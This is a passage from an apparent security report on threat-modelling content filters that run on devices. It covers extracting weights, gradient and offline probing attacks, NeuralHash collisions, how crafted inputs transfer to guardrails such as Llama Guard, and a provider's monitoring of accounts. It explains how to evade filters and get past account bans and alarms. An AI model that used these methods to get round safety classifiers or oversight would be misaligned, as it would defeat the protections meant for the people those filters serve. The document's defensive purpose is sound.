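Rounding is one reason that neural networks are harder to recover than cipher keys. In the 16-bit number format that Qaiss and colleagues studied, the next number after 8 is about 8.008. If the running sum is 8 and the next weight adds 0.003, the result rounds back to 8, so many different small weights would leave the same signal. Deeper layers also receive less varied data, which gives the attacker fewer ways to tell candidate weights apart.

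Realistic noise made the attack much less effective. Qaiss and colleagues estimated the noise level from an earlier experiment on a real chip and simulated 12.24 million traces of a trained image classifier. The attack exactly recovered only about 34% of the weights in the first layer and less than 2% in the second. They conclude that full recovery of a realistic trained model remains an open problem.

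A partial copy can still help someone who wants to fool a filter. In the noise-free simulations, an attacker who kept the recovered early layers and retrained the rest needed less training data. Adversarial examples made on the resulting model also fooled the original more often than examples made on a model trained from scratch.

The results may not carry over directly to filters on phones. Many phone filters store their weights in 4 bits, which leaves far fewer possible values for each weight, and Qaiss and colleagues say models using whole-number arithmetic may be easier to attack. But language-model filters are much larger than the image classifiers in these experiments, and the researchers doubt their methods would scale to large language models.

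A filter is easier to copy if it was built from a public model. Developers often adapt such a model by training only a small set of added or changed weights. *Kraken* (2026) points out that the attacker then needs to recover only those weights, because the rest are public. The same study includes the first analysis of a large language model's electromagnetic signals measured from a distance. Huang and colleagues describe research that recovered disguised private weights by comparing them with the public weights they came from.

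An owner who can read the model from a file or from memory has no reason to measure physical signals. These signals matter mainly when the provider keeps the whole model inside isolated hardware and the owner has no other way to copy it.

### Recording likelihood, cost and spread

A useful entry in a threat model states who might extract the filter, what they would obtain and by when. For example, a reviewer can challenge the claim that "someone will probably publish a working copy within a year of release". The statement "extraction is possible" is true of almost any on-device filter, so it doesn't help anyone choose a defence.

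Likelihood depends on the number of people trying as well as the difficulty. If $n$ people try independently and each has a probability $p$ of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If 100 people each have an independent 2% chance of copying the model, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a strong defence may stop everyone for the same reason. Even so, the estimate should allow for many more attempts on a filter that is on by default than on an opt-in one.

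An estimate of the resources an attacker needs should include skilled time, equipment and any account or device. It helps to estimate the first extraction separately, because getting another copy takes almost no effort once somebody publishes the model. The two-hour limit that Sun and colleagues set is a reasonable starting point for an encrypted model in a standard format, but not a safe minimum, because some of their extractions took less than an hour and tools have improved since 2020.

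Spread is the number of devices that one successful extraction affects. Sun and colleagues recovered models from 18 apps, but the same models appeared in 347 of the 866 apps that used encryption. One model that checks whether a live person is in front of the camera appeared in 81 apps. A guardrail provider normally ships the same weights to every phone of a given type, so one extracted copy reveals the filter on all of them. Encrypting each phone's copy with a different key does not prevent this if the decrypted weights are identical.

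The table gives rough starting estimates for a popular filter. They are judgements based on these studies, and a defender should replace them with test results from the actual product.

| How the provider ships the filter | Likelihood of extraction | Cost of the first extraction | Does one success expose every device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model, unmodified | Certain | Almost nothing | Yes, except for private thresholds and policies |
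| Private model in an unencrypted file | Very high | Minutes to hours | Yes, for that version |
| Encrypted file, standard format, readable in ordinary memory | High | Hours to days of skilled work | Yes, for that version |
| Encrypted file, custom format, readable in ordinary memory | Moderate to high | Uncertain, possibly weeks | Yes, for that version |
| Whole model readable only in isolated hardware | Lower, depending on the hardware | Specialist skills and probably equipment | Yes, if the weights are the same |

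"Exposes" here means only that the attacker can study the filter that other people use. An update that changes the model's behavior can make the stolen copy less useful, but an update that changes only the encryption leaves the copy as accurate as before. The entry should therefore name the model version, and the defender should revise the entry whenever the weights, file format or hardware protection changes.

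## Comparing an attacker who holds the model with one who faces a cloud filter

How much a copy of the filter helps an attacker depends on the kind of content the filter checks and how closely a cloud provider would have monitored them.

### Gradients, the threshold and unlimited tries

A gradient attack uses the slopes of the model's score to decide which way to change each part of an input. Take an image of 560 by 560 pixels, and suppose that making any one pixel a single brightness level lighter or darker, out of 256 levels, moves the score by 0.000002. If the attacker changes all 313,600 pixels at random, the ups and downs mostly cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.001. If the attacker knows the right direction for each pixel, the effects add up:

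$$313{,}600 \times 0.000002 \approx 0.63$$

That would take an image from a score of 0.95 to 0.32, below a threshold of 0.50. Both changes are equally faint to the eye, but the calculated one has 560 times the effect on the score. Real slopes differ from pixel to pixel and change with the image, so attackers normally take several small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

If a cloud filter returns only verdicts, an image that scores 0.51 and one that scores 0.99 are both blocked, and the attacker can't tell whether the last change helped. An attacker who holds the model sees every small change in the score and knows from the threshold when to stop. They can also see how far below the threshold an altered image scores, which matters if an app later compresses the image, because compression can change the score.

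Offline probing requires no mathematics. Shieldstral missed about 4% of the unsafe items in the test described earlier. At that rate, someone who ran 1,000 forbidden texts through a private copy would find about 40 that pass unaltered. A cloud user could find the same 40, but only by sending the provider all 1,000 texts, including about 960 that the filter would block.

### Why images are easier to alter than text

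A text filter splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. An attacker who holds the model can calculate gradients for those numbers, but a small step in the direction that lowers the filter's score almost always ends at a point that doesn't correspond to any token. The attacker then has to pick a real token and check whether it lowers the score.

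The gradient hints at which words matter, but the attacker still has to search for wording that works. A 20-word request with five acceptable choices for each word has about 95 trillion versions. Unlimited private tries are therefore probably more useful than gradients to an attacker rewording text, while gradients are more useful to one altering images.

A request that gets past a chatbot's filter also has to produce a useful answer. An attacker who fools the filter by disguising a request heavily won't get a useful answer if the chatbot misunderstands the request too. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper on cloud filters, includes grading instructions that count an answer as sufficient only if it covers a minimum number of the topics listed for that question.

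### Apple's plan to check photos on the phone

The best-documented attacks on a model that a company shipped to its users involve Apple's NeuralHash. It is a perceptual hash, which turns an image into a short code that should stay the same when someone resizes or compresses the image. A system can compare this code with those of known illegal images. NeuralHash can only recognise copies of images already on a list, so it is not a guardrail classifier. But it uses a neural network that runs on the user's device, so gradient attacks apply to it in the same way.

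Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, describe the calculation. A network with 1.8 million parameters reduces the image to 128 numbers. A second step combines these into 96 numbers, $y_1$ to $y_{96}$, and keeps only their signs:

$$h_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The 96 resulting bits are the hash. An attacker changes bit $i$ by pushing $y_i$ across its threshold at zero.

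Apple announced its plan on 5 August 2021, according to New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021). Apple's *Security Threat Model Review* (2021), published the same month, describes the design. The phone would hash each photo on its way to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage, and compare the hash with an encrypted list of hashes of known child sexual abuse material. The list would contain only entries supplied by at least two child-safety organisations operating under different governments.

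The phone could not determine whether a photo had matched. It would attach an encrypted record of the result to each upload, and Apple's servers could open the records of matching photos only after an account had passed a threshold, initially about 30 matches. The servers would then check low-resolution versions of those photos with a second, independent hash. If the photos matched again, Apple's staff would look at them before closing the account and reporting the user.

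Apple had tested NeuralHash on 100 million photos that were not abuse material and found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a much higher rate of one in a million, and set the threshold at 30 matches so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account stayed below one in a trillion. That estimate is plausible for accidental matches, because even a library of a million photos would produce only one on average, and 30 would be practically impossible. But the calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who can produce false matches on purpose. For that case, Apple relied on the second hash and the human reviewers.

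### The first collision and Apple's reply

Within two weeks of the announcement, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published a working reconstruction of NeuralHash. The developer didn't have to wait for the new feature because, as *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (Schneier, 2021) pointed out, the code was already in iOS 14.3. Hours after the reconstruction appeared, another user, whom OSNews names as Cory Cornelius, produced a collision, two clearly different images with the same hash.

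Apple told the news site Motherboard that people had analysed a generic version of NeuralHash, not the final one. According to Motherboard's *Apple Defends Its Anti-Child Abuse Imagery Tech After Claims of Hash Collisions*, Apple also said that the algorithm was never supposed to be secret and that a second, non-public algorithm on its servers would check the results. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions as well. Nicholas Weaver of the International Computer Science Institute thought an attacker could do little with them except "annoy Apple's response team with some garbage images".

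Weaver's argument is good for false matches. The attacker would need hashes from the encrypted list, or illegal images to calculate them from. They would then have to get about 30 altered images into the victim's photo library, fool a second model they had never seen, and get past a person who could see that the images were harmless.

Apple's server checks did much less to prevent missed detections. The second hash would examine only photos that had already matched on the phone, so a photo altered to avoid a match would never reach it. Apple's review lists seven security and privacy requirements for the scanning system, and none concerns illegal photos that escape detection. The blog Educated Guesswork offers no clear countermeasure. The main option it gives is keeping NeuralHash secret, which would have undercut Apple's promise that outsiders could verify the software.

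The review has the same gap for a feature closer to today's guardrail filters, a classifier in Apple's Messages app that warns children about sexually explicit images. Apple considers someone who sends a child a harmless picture that the classifier mistakes for an explicit one. It concludes that the damage is small, because the child or a parent can see the mistake by looking at the picture. It doesn't discuss the more worrying attack, in which a sender alters an explicit picture so that the child gets no warning.

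Schneier complained that Apple "never seemed to consider the adversarial context of the system as a whole". The criticism is fair about evasion but too harsh about false matches, which Apple had planned for in some detail.

### The end of the plan

Apple postponed the scanning later in 2021, after the digital-rights group EFF delivered a petition with more than 60,000 signatures, and dropped the tool in December 2022. In a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign, Apple (2023) said it had concluded that the system was not practically possible without endangering users' security and privacy. It said that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new targets, and that governments might demand searches for other kinds of content. It also mentioned innocent people whom other companies' systems had flagged over ordinary pictures of their babies.

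The letter does not mention collisions or altered images, so it would be wrong to cite NeuralHash as a system that Apple withdrew because researchers had broken it. Apple also continued to check images on the device. According to the letter, Apple had extended the Messages feature to video and other parts of the system, and turned it on by default for children's accounts.

### How reliably the attacks worked

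Struppek and colleagues took NeuralHash from a Mac and measured how often they could change its output. They ran their gradient attacks on 10,000 photos from ImageNet, a standard research collection. They used hashes of 20,580 dog photos in place of the real list of illegal images.

They first tested whether they could force a false match. For each photo, they chose the dog hash that was already closest and altered the photo until its hash was identical. This worked for 90.81% of the photos, after about 1,200 steps on average. The altered photos often had patches of colour, some conspicuous but many hard to notice. Choosing the closest of 20,580 targets makes the task easier, but someone trying to frame a user would have the same freedom, because a match with any entry on the list would be enough.

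Avoiding a match was much easier. The researchers tried three methods and counted an attempt as a success if it changed at least one of the 96 bits.

| Goal | What the attack could change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Force a match with a chosen hash | Whole image | 90.81% |
| Change the hash | Whole image | 100% |
| Change the hash | Only the edges of objects | 99.95% |
| Change the hash | As few pixels as possible | 98.21% |

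When the attack could alter the whole image, it needed about five steps on average. The few-pixel version changed an average of 21.5 pixels, or 0.017% of the image.

Counting a single changed bit as success is generous to the attacker, since a system could also treat nearly identical hashes as a match. So the researchers repeated the whole-image attack and required larger differences, up to more than half of the bits. The hashes of two unrelated images differ in about half of their bits, so a hash changed that much no longer shows any connection to the original. The attack still succeeded every time, and the altered images scored 0.96 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

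An attacker doesn't always need the model to evade detection. Struppek and colleagues also applied ordinary photo edits to about 1.28 million images. Moderate compression changed only about 2% of the bits, but some other edits changed more than 30%. Edits like these are often visible, and an attacker needs a copy of the model to check whether they worked. Having a copy also lets the attacker make a much smaller change.

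The researchers also used their copy to look for a privacy leak. They calculated the hashes of 732,000 labelled photos and trained a second network to guess each photo's category from its hash alone. It chose correctly among 1,000 categories 4.3% of the time, against 0.1% for random guessing. A single hash therefore leaks little, though a large set of hashes from one person could reveal more. The experiment also illustrates unlimited use, since none of the calculations went through Apple's servers.

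*Breaking SafetyCore* reports that researchers could alter images so that Google's nudity filter, a guardrail classifier in current use, misclassified them. The researchers work for Skyld, a company that sells protection for AI models.

### False matches without an attacker

NeuralHash also makes mistakes on unaltered images. To look for these mistakes, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel took the model from an iPhone and hashed 202,599 photos of celebrities' faces, four blurred versions of the same photos, and an equally large set of images without people (*Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, USENIX Security 2026).

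If all 96 bits were random and independent, the first accidental collision should appear after about $2^{48}$ hashes, or 281 trillion. Among the unblurred faces, it appeared after about 70,000. Those faces produced 12 false matches, involving 24 photos. Strong blurring raised the number of false matches to 270. The images without people produced none.

Faces resemble each other in ways that NeuralHash captures. For images without people, each bit was a 1 about half the time. For unblurred faces, 30 of the 96 bits were clearly skewed toward 0 or 1, and many bits were correlated, positively or negatively. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that, as a result, the 96-bit hash behaves like a random code of about 31 bits for faces.

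Misses were more common. The researchers had identified at least 4,629 photos that were duplicates or near-duplicates of others in the set and should have matched. NeuralHash missed about two thirds of them. This test required identical hashes. Accepting near matches would have reduced the misses but produced more false matches.

Apple reproduced all of the results and told the researchers it was looking into solutions. NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, although the company has not said how it uses the system. A newer version that appeared on Macs in early 2024 had similar rates of false matches.

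The paper presents these as the first accidental collisions in NeuralHash, but *NeuralHash collisions* (2021), by the software company Roboflow, had already reported two. Roboflow searched 1.43 million ImageNet photos and found that a nail matched a ski and a hatchet matched a worm. Those photos form about a trillion pairs, so the rate was one false match per 500 billion pairs. The celebrity set had one per 1.7 billion, a rate roughly 300 times as high. A defender who tests a filter on general photos could therefore badly underestimate its errors on the photos that matter.

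The findings are harder to apply to a real scanning system. The paper projects that in a collection of 100 million unblurred face photos, about 5% would share a hash with a different photo. This figure covers matches between any two photos in the collection, whereas Apple would have compared each photo with a fixed list. As a rough illustration, if the list held a million hashes, a user had 10,000 photos, and both consisted entirely of celebrity-style portraits, the measured rate would give about six false matches, well below Apple's threshold of 30. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge that Apple's threshold and human review would reduce false reports, and that they could not test real abuse material.

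These errors matter to a threat model even though no attacker causes them, because someone with a private copy of the model can search a large collection for images it already misclassifies and pass those on unaltered. Independent researchers need the same access to check a company's claims, and they could not have run this study on a secret cloud model with a strict query limit.

### What a cloud provider can see and do

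Documents from Anthropic and from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, show how cloud providers monitor accounts and respond to misuse in practice.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three AI laboratories of training their own models on Claude's answers. By the time it published its findings, it had traced more than 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The laboratories wanted Claude's abilities and were not trying to defeat a filter, but the case shows how much a provider can reconstruct from its records. Anthropic had to connect the accounts to see the campaign, because an average of about 670 exchanges per account might not stand out among ordinary heavy users.

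OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that look for signs of harmful activity in what users write and how they behave. Trained staff then assess the accounts and conversations these systems flag. OpenAI may disable an account, ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. A provider can also respond without a ban. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company has trained in an extra adjustment for users flagged as potentially high risk.

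A provider that can replace its filter quickly can learn from both failed and successful attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company has strengthened its safeguards against cyber abuse with every major launch since February 2026, and that it uses classifiers and also analyzes the records later. One launch added filters that read the main model's internal activity as well as its text.

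Anthropic pays people to find weaknesses before attackers do. The title of its 2025 paper refers to thousands of hours of such testing. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) describe the next version in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They credit government institutes in the UK and the US, testers recruited through the security company HackerOne, and a colleague who supported monitoring of the classifiers on real traffic.

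These advantages don't make a cloud filter safe. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) report that they cheaply built close imitations of three commercial chatbots' guardrails using only the chatbots' answers. An attacker can study such an imitation in private, although the provider had a chance to notice the queries used to build it.

A secret model can also leak. Microsoft has never published the details of PhotoDNA, which hundreds of companies use to find known abuse images, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested it using leaked code. On the unblurred faces, a strict setting gave one false match and missed 24% of the near-duplicates, while a looser setting gave 32 and missed 18%.

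A cloud provider that immediately deletes every request to protect users' privacy loses much of its ability to recognise a returning attacker. A comparison with an on-device filter should therefore assume only the records the provider will actually keep.

### A thousand tries in the cloud and on a phone

Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 tries to find a version of an image that passes. NIST's figure for recent attacks without access to the model is typically below that, so this is a cautious assumption. The cloud provider allows 100 checks per account per day. Each try has a 0.5% chance of raising an alarm, and the provider closes the account at the first alarm. The chance that one account completes all 1,000 tries is

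$$(1 - 0.005)^{1000} \approx 0.7\%$$

On the attacker's own copy, each check takes two seconds and nobody counts.

| | Cloud filter, one account | Attacker's own copy |
|---|---|---|
| Time for 1,000 tries | 10 days | About 33 minutes |
| Tries the provider can record | All of them | None |
| Chance of finishing without an alarm | 0.7% | 100% |
| Can the provider change the filter during the attack? | Yes | No |

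The 0.7% figure overstates the cloud filter's strength because the attacker can open another account. A thousand tries raise five alarms on average, so someone who starts again after each closure needs about six accounts. If the provider gets better at spotting near-identical images and catches 5% of tries, the attacker needs about 51. If it can also link new accounts to old ones, the attacker needs more than a new email address after each closure. A reviewer should therefore ask how hard it is to open an account, as well as how many queries each account allows.

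With gradients, the attacker may need far fewer than 1,000 tries. Struppek and colleagues needed about five steps to change a hash, which would take seconds on an ordinary computer.

A cloud filter loses most of its advantage if the attacker can practise on a public copy or a closely related model, though how much this helps depends on how often inputs altered to fool the practice model also fool the filter.

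### Getting the altered input to the filter

An altered input still has to reach the victim's filter intact, which Huang and colleagues consider the key challenge in using such attacks on phones. When someone sends an altered nude image to a stranger, most messaging apps compress it, and the receiving phone then resizes it before its filter checks it. An image that barely passed on the sender's computer may no longer pass after those changes. But compression is not a dependable defence. It had little effect on NeuralHash, and an attacker who owns the same phone and app can send test images between their own accounts to see what arrives.

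An owner trying to evade the filter on their own phone can avoid these changes by opening a saved image directly in the app. But a filter on a live camera is harder to attack with gradients, whoever holds the phone. The attacker has no finished file to adjust pixel by pixel, because the image depends on the light, the angle and sensor noise. Altering the image between the camera and the filter would require changing the phone's software, and someone who can do that may find it easier to skip the filter.

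A threat model's entry for altered inputs should describe every step between the attacker's file and the model, including any cropping, resizing or compression. Testers can then send altered images through those steps and measure how many still pass. A success rate measured directly on the model, such as the 100% for NeuralHash, is a reasonable estimate for an owner who controls the input but closer to an upper limit for an outsider.

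## Estimating whether inputs crafted on one copy work elsewhere

An altered image that gets past the filter on the attacker's own phone helps against other people only if it also gets past theirs. Researchers usually express this transfer as a rate:

$$\text{transfer rate} = \frac{\text{crafted inputs that also fool the target}}{\text{crafted inputs that fool the attacker's copy}}$$

The count should leave out inputs that the target would have misjudged anyway. Otherwise its ordinary mistakes look like successful attacks.

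The target may be an identical copy of the filter on another phone, a different model on another phone, or a filter in the cloud. Published transfer rates range from below 1% to 100%, so a threat model needs a separate estimate for each type of target.

### An identical copy on another phone

An input crafted on one copy will always work on an identical copy, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*. Chip differences and image compression mainly matter for inputs that barely pass the classifier, so a defender should assume a transfer rate close to 100%.

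In *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the usual defences against adversarial examples lower this rate. One such defence, adversarial training, trains a model on many altered inputs so that it learns to classify them correctly. This helps against an attacker who has to craft inputs on a different model. But if every phone holds the same hardened model, the attacker can extract it and look for inputs that fool it. In the experiments, adversarial training stopped 0% of the attacks from one device on another.

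A network with random elements, which can give different answers to the same input, stopped at most 5.19% of attacks. When the attacker could try each input ten times, it stopped 0.78%. The attacker can run their own copy repeatedly and choose inputs that work on average across runs.

Training a separate model for each device worked better, stopping 44.29% of attacks with the weakest alterations and 29.83% of those with the strongest. But a provider can't realistically train a separate model for each of several million phones.

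### Giving each user a different version

Zhang, Chen and colleagues propose VeilNN, a method that needs less computation and turns one trained model into many variants. It adds groups of neurons whose effects cancel out, and it splits, merges and inserts layers. It also makes small changes to the weights.

Rearranging the network makes the original model harder to reconstruct, but it can't prevent transfer by itself, because a network that gives exactly the same answers also makes the same mistakes. The protection against transfer has to come from the changed weights, which shift the boundary between the classes a little differently in each variant.

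The paper offers a mathematical argument for this. A layer responds more strongly to some patterns in its input than to others, and a list of numbers $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ describes these strengths. VeilNN changes each number slightly. For two variants with strengths $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma'_i$, the similarity between the best directions of attack is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i \sigma'_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i'^2}}$$

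A value of 1 means the directions are the same, and the paper's upper limit on transfer is proportional to this value. But if VeilNN changes no strength by more than 10%, the value can't fall below about 0.98. The formula therefore guarantees very little reduction in transfer, and the case for VeilNN depends on its experiments.

Across five attack methods, an average of 49.19% of attacks failed on other devices, ranging from 43.74% to 57.71% depending on the method. The highest failure rate in a single result was 81.19%, but a defender shouldn't rely on it because the attacker chooses the method. The attacker also chooses how much to alter the input. In the comparison with retraining, the share of attacks that VeilNN stopped fell from 56.92% to 35.29% as the alterations grew stronger.

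The results also depended on which version the attacker held:

| Attacker's copy | Target | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| One user's variant | Other users' variants | 45.51% |
| One user's variant | The original model | 41.61% |
| The original model | Users' variants | 80.03% |

The provider therefore has to keep the original secret. That is impossible if the original is a public model such as Llama Guard, so in that case 80% is a more sensible starting estimate than 46%.

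Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran these tests on ordinary image classifiers, not guardrail models. They counted any wrong label as a success, such as a cat labelled as a dog. Someone evading a guardrail needs forbidden content to be labelled as allowed, and the success rate for that specific error could be higher or lower.

The variants' accuracy also differed from the original's by 3.29% on average at the recommended settings. A filter that misses 4% of forbidden content would miss about 7% if its accuracy on that content fell by that much. The provider would also have to check that one threshold suits every variant.

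Zhang, Xu and colleagues reported a much better result for an earlier method of varying copies. In a test on traffic signs, only 0.5% of attacks carried over from one copy to another, compared with 6.5% between models trained separately. But their attacker could only send inputs to a copy and see its labels, and they suggest using isolated hardware to hide the weights. The VeilNN figures are a more realistic guide for a filter in ordinary phone memory, where the weights aren't hidden this way.

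An attacker can also collect several variants and look for inputs that fool all of them. *Adaptive Attractors* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) calls this a collusion attack and reports that, in a preliminary test, its protection weakened gradually as more copy holders worked together. For a phone filter, another variant may cost no more than a second-hand phone, or nothing if other owners share theirs. A threat model should assume that a serious attacker has at least a few variants.

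A provider could instead ship several models deliberately trained to differ. *What's in the box?!* (2021) reports less transfer within sets of three to eight such models. But if a provider spread eight versions evenly over 10 million phones, each would run on 1.25 million, and an input crafted on one phone would work on all the others with the same version.

### A newly trained model

The people an attacker wants to reach may have a different filter, perhaps because they use another brand of phone or have installed an update. The smallest difference arises when the developer retrains the same design from different random starting weights. Even in this case, published rates of how often inputs crafted on one model work on the other vary widely.

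*Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that images crafted on one model misled newly trained ones 7% to 17% of the time. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) found a corresponding rate of 35% for Magika, a Google model that identifies file types.

| Study | Task | Transfer to a retrained model |
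|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Recognising traffic signs | 6.5% |
| *Moving Target Defense* | Recognising images | 7–17% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Identifying file types | 35% |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Recognising images | 56–70% |

The attacker's goal probably explains part of the difference. The attacks in *Moving Target Defense* aimed for a particular wrong answer, and such attacks generally transfer less well than those where any wrong answer will do, as in the VeilNN experiments. The 6.5% comes from a method that searches for the smallest change that works, which leaves the input just across the decision boundary, where a slightly different model may well classify it differently. An attacker who wants the input to transfer can make a larger change.

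Retraining a filter with each update therefore helps somewhat, because it makes old crafted inputs less likely to work. But a defender who assumed a 6.5% success rate when the true rate was 60% would underestimate the number of successful attacks by a factor of about nine.

### A different guardrail model

Results from studies of actual guardrail models differ even more. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, measured deliberate false alarms in four models that judge images together with text. An attacker with full access to one guardrail model alters harmless photos so that the model flags them. Other people then find the photos online and use them in ordinary requests, which the service blocks.

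These photos triggered false alarms 75.6% to 85.9% of the time in the model they were made for, but only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time in the other three models. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' different vision encoders, which turn an image into numbers for the rest of the model. The low rate in other models suits the attacker they have in mind, a competitor who wants to disrupt one service without disrupting their own.

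People who use the targeted model remain at risk, since one altered photo could cause trouble on every phone that has the model. In a test on Llama Guard 3 Vision, compressing the photos only reduced the attack's success rate from 78.4% to 71.2%. The attacker could also choose which type of crime the model reported. About 80% of the photos designed to make the same model report violent crimes or sex-related crimes did so.

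Text filters have a similar weakness. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes attacks that make a chatbot's safeguards reject legitimate requests.

*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) tested whether texts altered to fool two small toxicity classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, also fool Llama Guard 2, a guardrail model with 8 billion parameters. The texts came from ToxiGen, which contains machine-written statements about minority groups, and Jigsaw, which contains comments written by people.

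| Collection | Transfer, all texts | Transfer, toxic texts only |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 8–15% | 31–42% |
| Jigsaw | 1.8–3.1% | 19–26% |

Comparing the 31–42% for ToxiGen with the 1.8–3.1% for Jigsaw would be misleading, because these figures include harmless texts that the attack tried to turn into false alarms, and about 92% of the Jigsaw test comments were harmless. The last column is the relevant one for an attacker trying to get abuse past a filter, and the gap between the collections is much smaller there.

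Even the 19–26% rate is unreliable. Llama Guard 2's categories include hate speech but not ordinary rudeness, and it flagged only about 6.5% of the toxic Jigsaw comments before they were altered. The test set had 583 toxic comments, so the rate probably rests on a few dozen that Llama Guard 2 would otherwise have flagged. An attacker would not have needed to change most of the others.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also attacked Llama Guard 2 directly, using its weights, and succeeded on 80.45% of 2,000 ToxiGen texts. Access to the target model therefore increased the success rate by a factor of about two or more, even for text.

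*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (Nahin, Askari et al., 2026) reports that prompts developed against a language model, rather than any particular guardrail, passed four guardrail classifiers about 82% of the time on average.

### Why the rates differ so much

The studies measure different errors. Shi and colleagues tried to get harmless content blocked, while Furniturewala and Zubiaga's toxic-text figures are for forbidden content that gets through. A filter can resist one kind of error and still be vulnerable to the other. Raising the threshold makes false alarms harder to cause and misses easier, so a defender needs a separate transfer rate for each error, even for a single pair of models.

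Whether an attack transfers also depends on its form. A faint pattern in an image may exploit the way one encoder processes pixels and have no effect on another. An altered sentence still consists of real words, which every text filter reads, so it is more likely to fool several filters. Prompts that no one has tuned to a particular guardrail can't depend on its quirks. If they pass, they probably exploit a weakness that many guardrails share, so replacing one guardrail with another may not help much.

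Models also differ less when they have a common origin. *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) compared 19 pairs of large image classifiers and smaller models for devices. It measured the damage that inputs crafted on the small model did to the large one, as a percentage of the damage from inputs crafted on the large model itself. When the small model was made by storing the large model's weights in 8 bits instead of 32, the figure was 100%. For separately trained small models with other designs, it was about 45% to 72% on one image dataset and 28% to 35% on another, using the stronger of two attacks.

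This is a problem for a provider that compresses its cloud filter to fit on a phone, because compression that preserves the filter's verdicts well also tends to preserve its weaknesses.

### From the phone to a cloud filter

Suppose an attacker has modified 10,000 forbidden items so that they pass the filter on a phone. A cloud filter would have caught all of the unmodified versions. The number of modified items that pass the cloud filter depends on how the two filters are related.

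| Cloud filter | Items that pass | Items it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Same model as on the phone | 10,000 | 0 |
| Original model, with a VeilNN variant on the phone (41.61%) | 4,161 | 5,839 |
| Different model, 42% transfer | 4,200 | 5,800 |
| Different model, 31% transfer | 3,100 | 6,900 |

The top row assumes that both filters use the same threshold and prepare their inputs the same way. The 31% and 42% come from the experiment with toxic text, so they are only illustrative for other content.

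A different model lets thousands of items through, but it also catches thousands, and each one gives the provider a chance to notice the attack. With the same model on the server, the provider gets no such warning. An attacker who needs only one success has better odds than the table suggests. If each version of an item has an independent 31% chance, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is

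$$1 - (1 - 0.31)^5 \approx 84\%$$

The true figure is likely to be lower, because a filter that catches one version will often catch similar ones.

Google had published Magika, a model that identifies file types, and Gmail used the same weights on its servers to decide which malware scanner should examine an attachment. Using the public copy, Nasr and colleagues could make the model misidentify 90% of files by changing a few bytes. If Gmail had used a retrained version, the rate would have dropped to the 35% in the earlier table, with 10 bytes changed. But an attacker could have raised the rate almost to the original level by training additional models on similar data and looking for changes that fooled all of them.

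Nasr and colleagues therefore added a step that scrambles the input with a secret key before the model reads it, and trained the model on scrambled inputs. Even an attacker who had trained 512 substitute models and could change 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. Google put this version into Gmail. The defence depends on the key staying on the server, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that someone with full access to the system could still succeed. On a phone, the owner might extract the key along with the model.

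### Why queries to the server help

An attacker who can also query the cloud filter can use the copy on the phone to choose which changes to try, then test them on the server to see which ones transfer. This saves most of the queries that an attacker without a copy would need to find a promising direction.

Hong and colleagues measured the saving with a limit of 4,000 queries per image. The last column below assumes, as in the earlier comparison of cloud and phone, that each query has a 0.5% chance of raising an alarm.

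| Model the attacker holds | Average queries | Success rate | Chance of that many queries without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy of the server's model | 14 | 100% | 93% |
| Same design, trained separately | 864 | 82% | 1.3% |
| Different small design (NASNet) | 1,486 | 67% | 0.06% |
| None | 3,047 | 28% | Practically zero |

These results are for small images in ten categories. On larger images, an attacker without a copy needed 2,559 queries on average and succeeded 38% of the time. With a compressed copy, the attacker again needed only about a dozen queries. Fourteen queries would hardly stand out in an ordinary user's history, and a limit of 100 queries a day would not slow this attacker.

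The same paper proposes a defence that retrains the device model so that its gradients point in different directions from the server's. For an 8-bit model, this reduced the relative damage done by transferred inputs from 100% to 31% on the small images, while accuracy stayed at 91%. But an attacker who could query the server still succeeded 74% of the time, with about 1,130 queries on average. The defence was much less effective on the larger images, where the attacker needed only 240 queries and succeeded 97% of the time. Nasr and colleagues tested a similar defence for Magika and found that an attacker could largely overcome it by training more models.

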